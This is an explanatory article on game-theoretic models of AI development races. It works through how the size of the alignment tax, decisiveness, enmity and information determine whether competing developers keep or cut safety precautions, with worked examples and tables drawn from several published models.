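# How the size of the alignment tax separates safe from reckless outcomes in models of AI races

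## What an alignment tax is in a race model, and what a threshold is

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the speed or performance a developer gives up by building an AI system that reliably does what people want, instead of an equivalent system without that assurance. The tax matters most when several developers, whether companies or states, compete to build a powerful system first, because whatever one gives up for safety may help a rival win. Since at least 2013, researchers have studied such competitions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, each developer picks a level of precaution, and the rules of the game determine who is likely to win and how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers can then work out how large the tax can get before competing developers stop accepting it.

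*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the alignment tax as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent but unaligned one. The definition comes from a 2019 talk on current work in AI alignment by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. markovial and Dakara warn in their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a research website, that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. They also report Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can make it smaller. Race models connect the two by giving a figure for how small the tax must be before rivals are willing to accept it.

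### Lost performance, lost speed, diverted resources

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then leading OpenAI's safety team, separates a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at some task), a development tax (researcher time, compute and pay for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the calendar time from having a trained model to having one aligned enough to release). He proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, its compute doubles and the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra).

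Race models represent all this with one or two variables. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats the tax as lost performance. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the same subtraction for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology.

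In some models, the tax is lost speed. In the two-company game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which concerns how language models play such races, a company that chooses Safe advances 1.0 steps a round and one that chooses Unsafe advances 1.5. The safe company gives up a third of the available speed, which means it takes 50% longer to cover the same distance. Anyone comparing taxes across models has to check which of these two figures is reported. Speed can also bring benefits before the race ends. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market's benefit each round in proportion to their speed. At speeds of 1.5 and 1, the team that ignores precautions would collect 60% of that benefit each round before anyone had won the race.

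Jensen and colleagues treat the tax as diverted resources. A developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. The size of the tax is an elasticity, the rate at which better performance makes safety harder to produce. Where it helps to compare models on one scale, τ (tau) is the fraction of speed or performance that a safe developer gives up.

### Two expectations about small taxes

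Some people who argue about AI policy without a formal model expect an alignment tax near zero to make safety competitive. In the limiting case, where aligning a system does not reduce its performance at all, markovial and Dakara write that "there is no reason to deploy an AI that is not aligned".

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the tax in dollars in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumes that the dangerous-capability tests in current American safety bills would cost a large company about $25 million, roughly 0.1% of the tens of billions needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that delay, staff and complexity bring the figure nearer 1%, and he allows perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a ten-to-one American lead in compute to about 9.8 to one,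 a change he calls "too small to matter".

A stronger version of this expectation is that the tax is negative. *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax* describes a technique invented for safety that improves general capabilities so much that even companies interested only in profit would have to adopt it to stay competitive. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks this has largely happened already, because pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Leike's post provides some evidence for this view. Human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But that result measures helpfulness, and Leike notes that it leaves out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which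 may carry a tax of their own. Customers who pay for a model that follows instructions may not be willing to pay for months of testing before its release.

The other expectation is that intense rivalry makes even a small tax intolerable. Leike, who holds this view most clearly, writes that in a competitive market "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", because customers can switch suppliers at little cost and will over time leave one that is 10% more expensive. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk* argues more bluntly that, for both start-ups and incumbents under pressure, alignment taxes "start to look a lot like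 inefficiencies to be eliminated".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the claim to states, arguing that American and Chinese developers are rationally minimising the tax to move as fast as they can. Its evidence is that major laboratories closed safety teams. This evidence is weak, because a closure shows that a company cut something, but not how large the tax was or whether rivalry was the reason for the cut.

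Employees of the AI companies now say something similar. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories hold that no laboratory can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls the company's founding hope of a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, but also warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

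Alexander and Leike disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Alexander is considering a leader with ten times its rival's compute, and he concedes that if his estimate is ten times too low and several such costs add up, they could tip a close race. Leike is considering companies with nearly equal models. He also discusses AI systems that do alignment research and face no rival, for which he thinks a tax of ten or even a hundred times the untaxed cost could be acceptable. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%, which a developer can afford when nobody undercuts it. Both therefore make the tolerable tax depend on how close the contest is, but neither gives a rule for how much.

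### A game with two developers

A small game, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, illustrates how such a rule can arise. Two equally capable developers each choose to be safe or reckless. If they make the same choice, each wins with probability 1/2. A reckless developer facing a safe one wins with probability 1/2 + kτ, where τ is the tax and k is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. The product kτ is at most 1/2, where the reckless developer is certain to win. A reckless winner causes a disaster with probability p, and a safe winner never causes one. Each developer's payoff is 1 if it wins without causing a disaster and 0 otherwise.

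| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reckless | Safe | 1/2 + kτ | (1/2 + kτ)(1 − p) |
| Safe | Reckless | 1/2 − kτ | 1/2 − kτ |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose both are safe and one considers cutting precautions. It would pick up kτ of extra winning chance, and each unit of that is worth 1 − p, since a reckless victory ends in disaster with probability p. Against this, it would have won half the time anyway, and it now exposes those victories to the same risk, at a cost of p/2. The switch does not pay as long as kτ(1 − p) ≤ p/2, so "both safe" is an equilibrium when

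kτ ≤ p / (2(1 − p)).

Now suppose both are reckless, each with an expected payoff of (1 − p)/2. A developer that turns safe on its own receives 1/2 − kτ. It stays reckless if 1/2 − kτ ≤ (1 − p)/2, so "both reckless" is an equilibrium when

kτ ≥ p/2.

These two values are thresholds, points at which the kind of equilibrium changes. When p = 0.2, the first is 0.125 and the second is 0.1. They differ because a developer considering a switch to recklessness has a safe rival, while one considering a switch to safety has a reckless rival.

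When kτ is below 0.1, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. When it is above 0.125, recklessness is always better, so both developers finish with 0.4 when they could have had 0.5 each by staying safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the label Axios applies to the laboratories. Between the thresholds, each developer does best by copying the other, so both being safe and both being reckless are equilibria. At kτ = 0.11, a developer facing a safe rival gets 0.5 from safety and 0.488 from recklessness, while one facing a reckless rival gets 0.39 from safety and 0.4 from recklessness.

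When the tax is between the thresholds, a developer that is sure its rival is taking precautions does best to take them too, so inspection or some other credible assurance would be enough to maintain the safe equilibrium. Above the upper threshold of 0.125, assurance doesn't help, because a developer gains by cutting corners even when it knows its rival is safe. Only a penalty, a binding agreement or a lower tax will stop it. Calling the present situation a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that the tax is above the upper threshold.

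The probability of disaster is 0 in the safe equilibrium and p in the reckless one, whatever the size of the tax. With k = 1, research that cuts the tax from 30% to 15% leaves the probability at 20%, but a further cut to 9% reduces it to 0. If the tax is between 10% and 12.5%, either equilibrium can persist, so the outcome depends on whether the two developers started out safe or reckless.

The thresholds also change with p. If recklessness carries a 2% chance of disaster instead of 20%, the largest tax at which "both safe" still holds, again with k = 1, drops from 12.5% to about 1%. Assuming that adding 1% to training costs takes 1% off performance, a tax of the size Alexander estimates would then be at or over the limit in an even race, so his argument depends heavily on the tenfold lead.

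### Decisiveness and enmity

The tax enters both conditions only as kτ, so raising decisiveness k has the same effect as raising the tax τ by the same proportion. With p at 0.2, raising k from 1 to 5 lowers the largest tolerable tax from 12.5% to 2.5%. The 10% tax that worries Leike is therefore compatible with a safe equilibrium when k is 1, but is four times the limit when k is 5.

Decisiveness comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who call it m and use a smooth curve instead of the straight line above. A state that leads by a performance gap d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning at m = 1 and 73% at m = 10. (For small leads the curve is nearly a straight line, and k corresponds to m/4.) They expect m to be low when the path to a technology is unclear and luck matters a lot, and high when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, so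 that it is clear how capability leads to success. In their model, under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, and usually more dangerous.

In some models, such as the 2026 game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the company with the most progress wins the whole final prize, so one extra Unsafe round decides the winner between otherwise matched companies. Under a rule like this, any positive tax, however small, leads to a reckless outcome in the two-developer game with p = 0.2. Companies in the 2026 game have another reason to be careful, because each Unsafe round raises the chance of a setback that wipes out the company's own winnings but not its rival's.

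The remaining parameter is enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues define as how bad a rival's success is for a team. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds first, where e now stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team is indifferent to who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The e = 1 case was implicit in the two-developer game, where the loser got nothing.

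With lower enmity, a developer gains less by cutting corners, because it already places some value on its rival winning safely. The condition for "both safe" becomes kτ(e − p) ≤ p/2. At e = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the largest tolerable tax is about 33% when k = 1, up from 12.5%. If enmity is no greater than p, no tax, however large, gives a developer a reason to abandon safety, since it would rather see its rival win safely than win recklessly itself. The tolerable tax falls quickly as decisiveness rises, and at k = 5, with e still at 0.5, it is only 6.7%.

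## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: full safety below a critical tax

The two-developer game allowed only two levels of precaution, but Armstrong and colleagues let any number of teams choose any level of safety from none to total. Their model has an exact threshold for the tax, which depends only on the number of teams and how much they mind losing to one another. This threshold applies only when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

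The team with the highest score, capability c minus safety s, wins the race. Each of the n teams has a random capability, with every value between 0 and μ (mu) equally likely. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity.

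The model has no parameter called a tax, but one can be calculated from μ. Going from no precautions to full safety lowers any team's score by one point, and capabilities are spread over μ points, so the tax is a share τ = 1/μ of the capability range. If μ is 10, the tax is 10%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ similarly, as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

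Because τ measures the tax as a share of the range of capability across teams, it can be large even when each team gives up little of its performance. In the model, a team at the top of the range gives up a fraction τ of its capability for full safety, and a team of average capability gives up 2τ. Only differences in score decide the race, so adding the same amount to every team's capability would not change the outcome. Suppose several laboratories have models that score between 95 and 100 on some scale of performance, and full safety lowers each score by one point. Each laboratory gives up about 1% of its performance, but τ is 20% because the range is only five points wide.

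### When no team knows its own capability

When they wrote, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, in which no team knows its own capability. Organisations knew their own resources and knowledge, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, the relevant equilibrium is one in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

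If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is ετ. Winning is worth s − (1 − e)s = es more to the team than a rival's win, so the team gains ετes. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The team therefore benefits from lowering its safety if τes is greater than 1/n.

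If τ is at most 1/(en), cutting corners doesn't pay even when everyone is fully safe. All the teams take full precautions, and the probability of disaster is 0. If τ is larger, they cut until the gain and the cost balance, at

s = 1/(τen),

and the disaster probability is 1 − 1/(τen). The cutting stops somewhere because carelessness shrinks the prize. The less safe everyone is, the less likely it is that there will be anything to win.

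The largest tax compatible with full safety is then:

| Number of teams | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| n = 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These limits are high. Even five teams that see a rival's success as no better than a disaster will accept a tax of 20% of the capability range, twice the figure that Leike thought might be prohibitive. They accept it because recklessness in this model adds a lot of risk for little advantage. Each point of score gained by cutting precautions adds a full point to the probability of disaster, so at τ = 0.1 a team that abandoned all its precautions would raise its chance of winning by less than ten percentage points and would make a disaster certain if it won. Real shortcuts may offer more advantage for less risk, such as several months' lead for a few percentage points of risk.

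Extra teams lower the threshold because each team has less to lose by cutting safety, not because the race becomes tighter. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by ετ whether there are two teams or twenty. But a team that would have won only one time in twenty puts fewer of its own victories at risk.

Above the threshold, the probability of disaster equals the proportion by which the tax would have to fall to reach the threshold. A tax of 1.25 times the threshold gives a 20% chance of disaster, and a tax of twice the threshold gives 50%. The probability rises gradually from zero, without the sudden jump seen in the two-developer game, so lowering the tax helps even if it stays above the threshold. For five teams at full enmity, research that cut the tax from 40% to 25% would reduce the probability of disaster from 50% to 20%.

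### Information removes the threshold

When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weaker teams have more reason to cut corners, because a strong team can expect to win without taking risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K = en − e + 1. However small the tax, a team near the bottom of the capability range takes few precautions, and such a team sometimes wins.

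With two teams, e = 1 and τ = 0.1, K is 2 and capabilities run from 0 to 10. A team cuts corners on safety only if its capability is below 2. The stronger team always wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4% of the time. In those cases the winner's average risk of disaster is one third, so the overall probability of disaster is about 1.3%.

When every capability is public, the gap Δ between the two strongest teams determines how safe the winner is. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to catch up, and winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two values are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without the runner-up undercutting it. When the gap is at least e, the leader can be fully safe.

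In the same example, the gap is smaller than one point in 19% of races, and the average risk in those races is about a half. The overall probability of disaster is therefore 9.7%, up from 0 with no information and about seven times as high as with private information.

The full formulas, with the tax written as τ, are these:

| What teams know | Disaster probability at a low tax | At a higher tax |
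|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, if τ ≤ 1/(en) | 1 − 1/(τen) |
| Their own capability | (τK)^n / (n + 1), if τ ≤ 1/K | 1 − n / ((n + 1)τK) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − [1 − (1 − τe)^(n + 1)] / ((n + 1)τe), if τ ≤ 1/e | 1 − 1 / ((n + 1)τe) |

For two teams at full enmity, they give:

| Tax τ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 0 | 5.3% | 18.7% |
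| 50% | 0 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

So the claim that a small tax is enough for safety is exactly true only in the first column. With private information, risk falls as τ to the power n, because a reckless winner requires all n teams to be weak at once. With two teams, halving the tax cuts the risk to a quarter. With public information, risk falls only in proportion to τ (it is close to neτ/2 when τ is small), because a single close rival is enough to create risk. To hold the probability of disaster at 1%, two bitter rivals could tolerate a tax of nearly 9% if their capabilities were private, but only 1% if they were public.

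The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know. At a tax of 10% and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the public-information risk from 9.7% to about 22%, but lowers the private-information risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, since the best of five teams is rarely a weak one. At a tax of 20%, five teams are more dangerous than two even when capabilities are private. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps. They also suggest that teams should share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret otherwise, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

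Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and Bova and colleagues show how a contract could lower it. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI, which makes losing the race less bad relative to winning it. If each firm pledges half and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, enmity of 1 acts like enmity of 0.625. The no-information threshold for five teams then rises from 20% to 32%, and the public-information risk for two teams at a 10% tax drops from 9.7% to 6.1%. If the firms place no value on the causes that receive the money, the pledge has no effect on their precautions. In the model, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so no firm has to worry about being the only one to join. However, a firm powerful enough to collect the windfall may also be powerful enough to break its promise and keep the money.

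### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with an advantage wins, however small the advantage is. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins, and luck matters more when the decisiveness m is lower. The 2013 model is the limit of theirs as m grows without bound.

When neither state knows its capability, full safety now requires

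τ ≤ 1/(2eL),

where L is the probability that a state's capability, after adding the luck in the contest, still lies between 0 and μ. In the 2013 model luck plays no part, L is 1 and the old threshold comes back. With more luck L is smaller and the states tolerate a larger tax. At full enmity the threshold rises from 50% to 54% when m = 10 and to 60% when m = 5, which is not much of a change. But if em is 2 or less, the threshold disappears, and no tax is large enough to make the states cut corners. At m = 2, a state that dropped every precaution against an equally capable, fully safe rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 88%. This is a big advantage, but useless when the victory is certain to end in disaster.

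Their larger disagreement with the 2013 paper is about information. As they see it, publishing capabilities has two effects. Some states learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others learn that they are close and cut precautions drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on m. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. (Having no information is never worse than having private information.) Close races explain this. Under public information in the 2013 model, two equally capable teams take no precautions, because the slightest advantage wins. When luck also affects the outcome, they choose s = 2/(em), which is 0.37 when m is 6. When capabilities are private, a state does not know whether the race is close, and it adjusts its precautions more slowly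 as luck becomes more important.

The reply is right that openness can lower the risk, but its main example has a very high tax. A μ of 1.44 means that full safety costs 69% of the capability range. Even in the 2013 model, public information can be the safer arrangement when the tax is that high and enmity is low. For enmity up to about 0.6, the 2013 formulas for two teams make public information the more dangerous one whenever

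τ < 3e / ((1 + e)² + e²).

At e = 0.5 this means any tax below 60%, and at e = 0.1 any tax below about 25%. (The inequality that Emery-Xu and colleagues print has a cube in place of the first square, which makes it stricter than it needs to be.)

When the tax is low, publicity remains dangerous even in a fairly noisy contest, so the older warning about information still applies. Take τ = 0.1, full enmity and m = 3, half the decisiveness at which their example switches over. Solving their equations for the two states' choices gives a disaster probability of about 5.6% when capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, it can't exceed the 1.3% of the 2013 model, since they prove that private-information risk only falls as the contest becomes less decisive. This is because, even with luck involved, the chance that the two states are close in capability shrinks in proportion to the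 tax, while the chance that both are weak shrinks with its square. Their argument for openness is therefore strongest when the tax is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. In the missile race of the late 1950s, by contrast, the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its arsenal. When the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

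There is only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the examples can illustrate the model's categories but can't test the model. Their outcomes are also hard to compare, because building a thousand missiles and rushing a satellite launch are different sorts of risk. And the main problem in the missile race was a false belief about who was ahead, whereas states in the model may not know a rival's capability but are never wrong about the odds.

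### The price of the last precaution

The threshold depends on the form of the score. With c − s, every step towards safety lowers the score by the same amount. Suppose the score is c − s² instead, so that early precautions lower it little and later ones lower it more. Full safety still lowers the score by one point in total, but the final step lowers it twice as much as before, and the threshold halves. Two teams at full enmity would then stay fully safe only up to a tax of 25%. Whether full safety survives therefore depends on how much the last precaution lowers the score, which can be a lot even when the total reduction is small. In a very bad race, the same change reduces the risk, because teams keep the early precautions. With five teams at full enmity and a tax of 100%, the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 68%.

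The threshold also depends on the assumption that capabilities are drawn uniformly. If they bunch towards the middle of the range, each team is more likely to have a rival just ahead of it, so a small cut in safety wins more races. When the likelihood rises in a straight line to a peak at μ/2 and then falls in the same way, the threshold for two teams at full enmity drops from 50% to 37.5%. The capabilities of real laboratories that hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips probably do bunch, which suggests that the uniform draw overstates the threshold.

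Another assumption is that only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's, because a losing state may have run risky tests during the race. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the threshold for two states at full enmity halves again, to 25%, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. Weaker states also tend to be less careful, so giving the loser more influence raises the risk further when each state knows its own capability.

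The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. A state either pauses, with full safety, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model also lets luck affect the outcome and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win. When that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest, and when it is small enough, both race. These outcomes match the 2013 findings, but the model adds two more, called Trust and Subversion, at intermediate levels of harm. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

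The laggard's behaviour is closer to the 2013 model than it looks. In that model, when information is public, the runner-up is already less careful than the leader, and at full enmity it takes no precautions at all. This doesn't affect the risk, because the runner-up never wins. Once luck gives it a chance of winning, its carelessness adds to the danger, which accounts for some of the 5.6% in the example above. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which experts disagree widely, so the boundaries between their four outcomes are less certain than the number of outcomes.

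The hardest assumption to defend is that each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but teams that can respond to cuts can also respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and both racing and slowing down are equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard.

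Conditions can also change during a race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast how long the work would take. Funding rose sharply, and the share going to safety fell. In the model's terms, m had risen, and a rise in m can take a race from below its threshold to above it without any change in the tax.

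## Han and colleagues: a race in which any speed advantage wins

The 2013 threshold of 1/(en) depends on unknown differences in capability. Because of these differences, a small cut in precautions rarely changes who wins. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race between equally capable teams with no element of luck, so a team with any speed advantage is certain to win. In their formulas, there is a wide range of risks at which safety is uncompetitive at any tax above zero.

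### How the race works

Two teams race to complete W steps of development, and in each round a team acts either safely or unsafely. A safe team completes one step a round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps a round, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish. Until one finishes, the teams divide a market worth b a round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

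A team that cuts corners in every round has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that does so in half its rounds has half that probability. In the main version of the model, the setback hurts only the team that took the risk. In each round, someone may also discover the shortcuts, with probability p_fo, and the unsafe team then earns nothing from the market that round.

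The alignment tax therefore consists of a loss of speed and a monetary cost. A safe team gives up a fraction τ = 1 − 1/s of the available speed and also pays c.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams that race in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. A team can be "always safe", "always unsafe" or "conditionally safe", which means it starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. From time to time, one team compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Teams do not work out their best reply to one another. Very occasionally, a team tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues look at which strategy most of the population uses in the long run.

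### Two boundaries in a short race

A race is short, in their sense, when the prize is worth far more per round than the market is. In their main example, B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 a round and the market 4. Market revenue and the cost c then hardly matter, and the payoffs per round come down to shares of the prize:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff per round | With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6 |
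|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) | 50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r)sB/W | 60 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) | 30 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). The prize cancels, which leaves

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate question. A strategy can take over the population only if it does well both when it is rare and when it is common. In practice, imitation favours the strategy that earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets B/(2W) from a safe opponent and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets (1 − p_r)sB/W and (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which add up to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W). Safety therefore wins out when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p_r), or

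p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe development is better for both teams, and imitation leads to it. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for both, at least by the model's accounting, and imitation leads there instead. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where both teams would be better off developing safely but the population ends up unsafe. The numbers in the table come from this zone, with a setback risk of 0.6. Each team gets 50 a round if both are safe, but a team that cuts corners alone gets 60, and if both cut corners, each gets 30.

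The conditionally safe strategy has the same upper boundary as the always-safe one because its retaliation comes too late. By the time a conditionally safe team responds to an unsafe rival, it is already a round behind. The two then move at the same speed, so the team never catches up and the rival wins the whole prize.

The risk of being found out does not deter unsafe teams either, because a team that is caught loses only one round's market revenue, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a team that is found out loses its market share for many rounds, and the result for the short race was exactly the same. To change behaviour in such a race, a regulator has to slow the unsafe team down or put the prize at risk.

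### What happens as the tax shrinks

Substituting 1 − τ for 1/s gives the boundaries in terms of the tax. Safety is better for both teams when p_r is above τ, and imitation selects it when p_r is above (2 + τ)/3. The dilemma zone between these boundaries is 2(1 − τ)/3 wide, so it grows as the tax shrinks. This follows from Han and colleagues' formulas, though they do not draw the conclusion.

| Unsafe speed s | Tax τ | Safety is better for both above | Imitation selects safety above | Width of the dilemma zone |
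|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

As the tax approaches zero, the zone approaches the whole range from 0 to 2/3. At exactly zero the zone vanishes, because safe and unsafe teams finish together and split the prize, so the unsafe teams gain nothing from the risk they take.

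When the setback risk is 10%, two unsafe teams each get 67.5 a round at s = 1.5, more than the 50 they would get by being safe, so private and common interest don't conflict. At s = 1.01, they each get only 45. Yet a team that cuts corners alone still gets 91, because a 1% speed advantage wins the same prize as a 50% advantage. Research that lowered the tax from 33% to 1% would remove nearly all the benefit two unsafe teams get from speed but leave almost all of the temptation to cut corners alone.

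Although the dilemma zone widens, the range of risks in which imitation selects unsafe development shrinks, from everything below 0.78 to everything below 0.67. That is a small change for a very large reduction in the tax. For any setback risk under two thirds, teams cut corners whatever the tax is, and the winner suffers a setback with probability p_r.

The lower boundary depends on a debatable choice to average payoffs per round, so that a team that finishes in two thirds of the time counts as having earned 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if the team can start another race of equal value as soon as it finishes, or if getting the technology sooner is worth proportionately more. If there is only one prize and its date doesn't matter, two unsafe teams get (1 − p_r)B/2 each and two safe ones get B/2 each, so safety is better for both at any positive risk. The condition for imitation to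 select safety then becomes p_r > 2/3 for every speed above 1, so the size of the tax makes no difference as long as it isn't zero.

The result also does not depend much on imitation. If each team instead chose its best reply, "both safe" would be an equilibrium when B/(2W) is at least (1 − p_r)sB/W, which means p_r of at least (1 + τ)/2. As the tax approaches zero, this boundary approaches 1/2, compared with 2/3 under imitation. "Both unsafe" is an equilibrium at every risk below 1, since a lone safe team gets nothing. With a tax near zero, the two assumptions therefore give different results for risks between 1/2 and 2/3, but neither supports safety below 1/2.

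The assumption that any lead wins does matter. In the two-developer game at the start, where an unsafe developer beats a safe one with probability 1/2 + kτ, imitation would select safety when kτ is below p/(2 − p). With a 20% risk, that limit is 0.11, which lies between the game's two thresholds of 0.1 and 0.125. In this game, a small enough tax makes safety competitive at any level of risk. Han and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which kτ stays at its maximum of 1/2 however small τ becomes.

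So the claim that even a tiny tax is ruinous depends on how the prize is awarded. It holds if a developer that finishes a week early takes everything, but not if a rival a week behind still has a fair chance of winning the prize or getting a good share of it.

More competitors make matters worse. With N teams, the collective boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, but the boundary for safety to spread rises to

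p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams at s = 1.5, the second boundary is 0.94, and even as the tax approaches zero it falls only to 0.91. With five teams in a race, it takes just one unsafe team to leave all the safe ones with nothing.

### When the race is long

Han and colleagues get almost the opposite result when the finish is so far away that the prize, spread over all the rounds, is worth much less than the market. In their example W is a million, so the prize comes to 0.01 a round, while the market is worth 4. Teams then care about what they earn along the way. Speed still brings a larger share of the market, but the cost of precautions and the chance of discovery now matter too.

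With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. Unsafe development is therefore better for the pair until the setback risk reaches 50%. If each unsafe team has a 50% chance of being discovered in each round, two of them earn 1.5 each on average, and the boundary drops to 33%. The boundary no longer depends on speed, because two equally fast teams share the same market.

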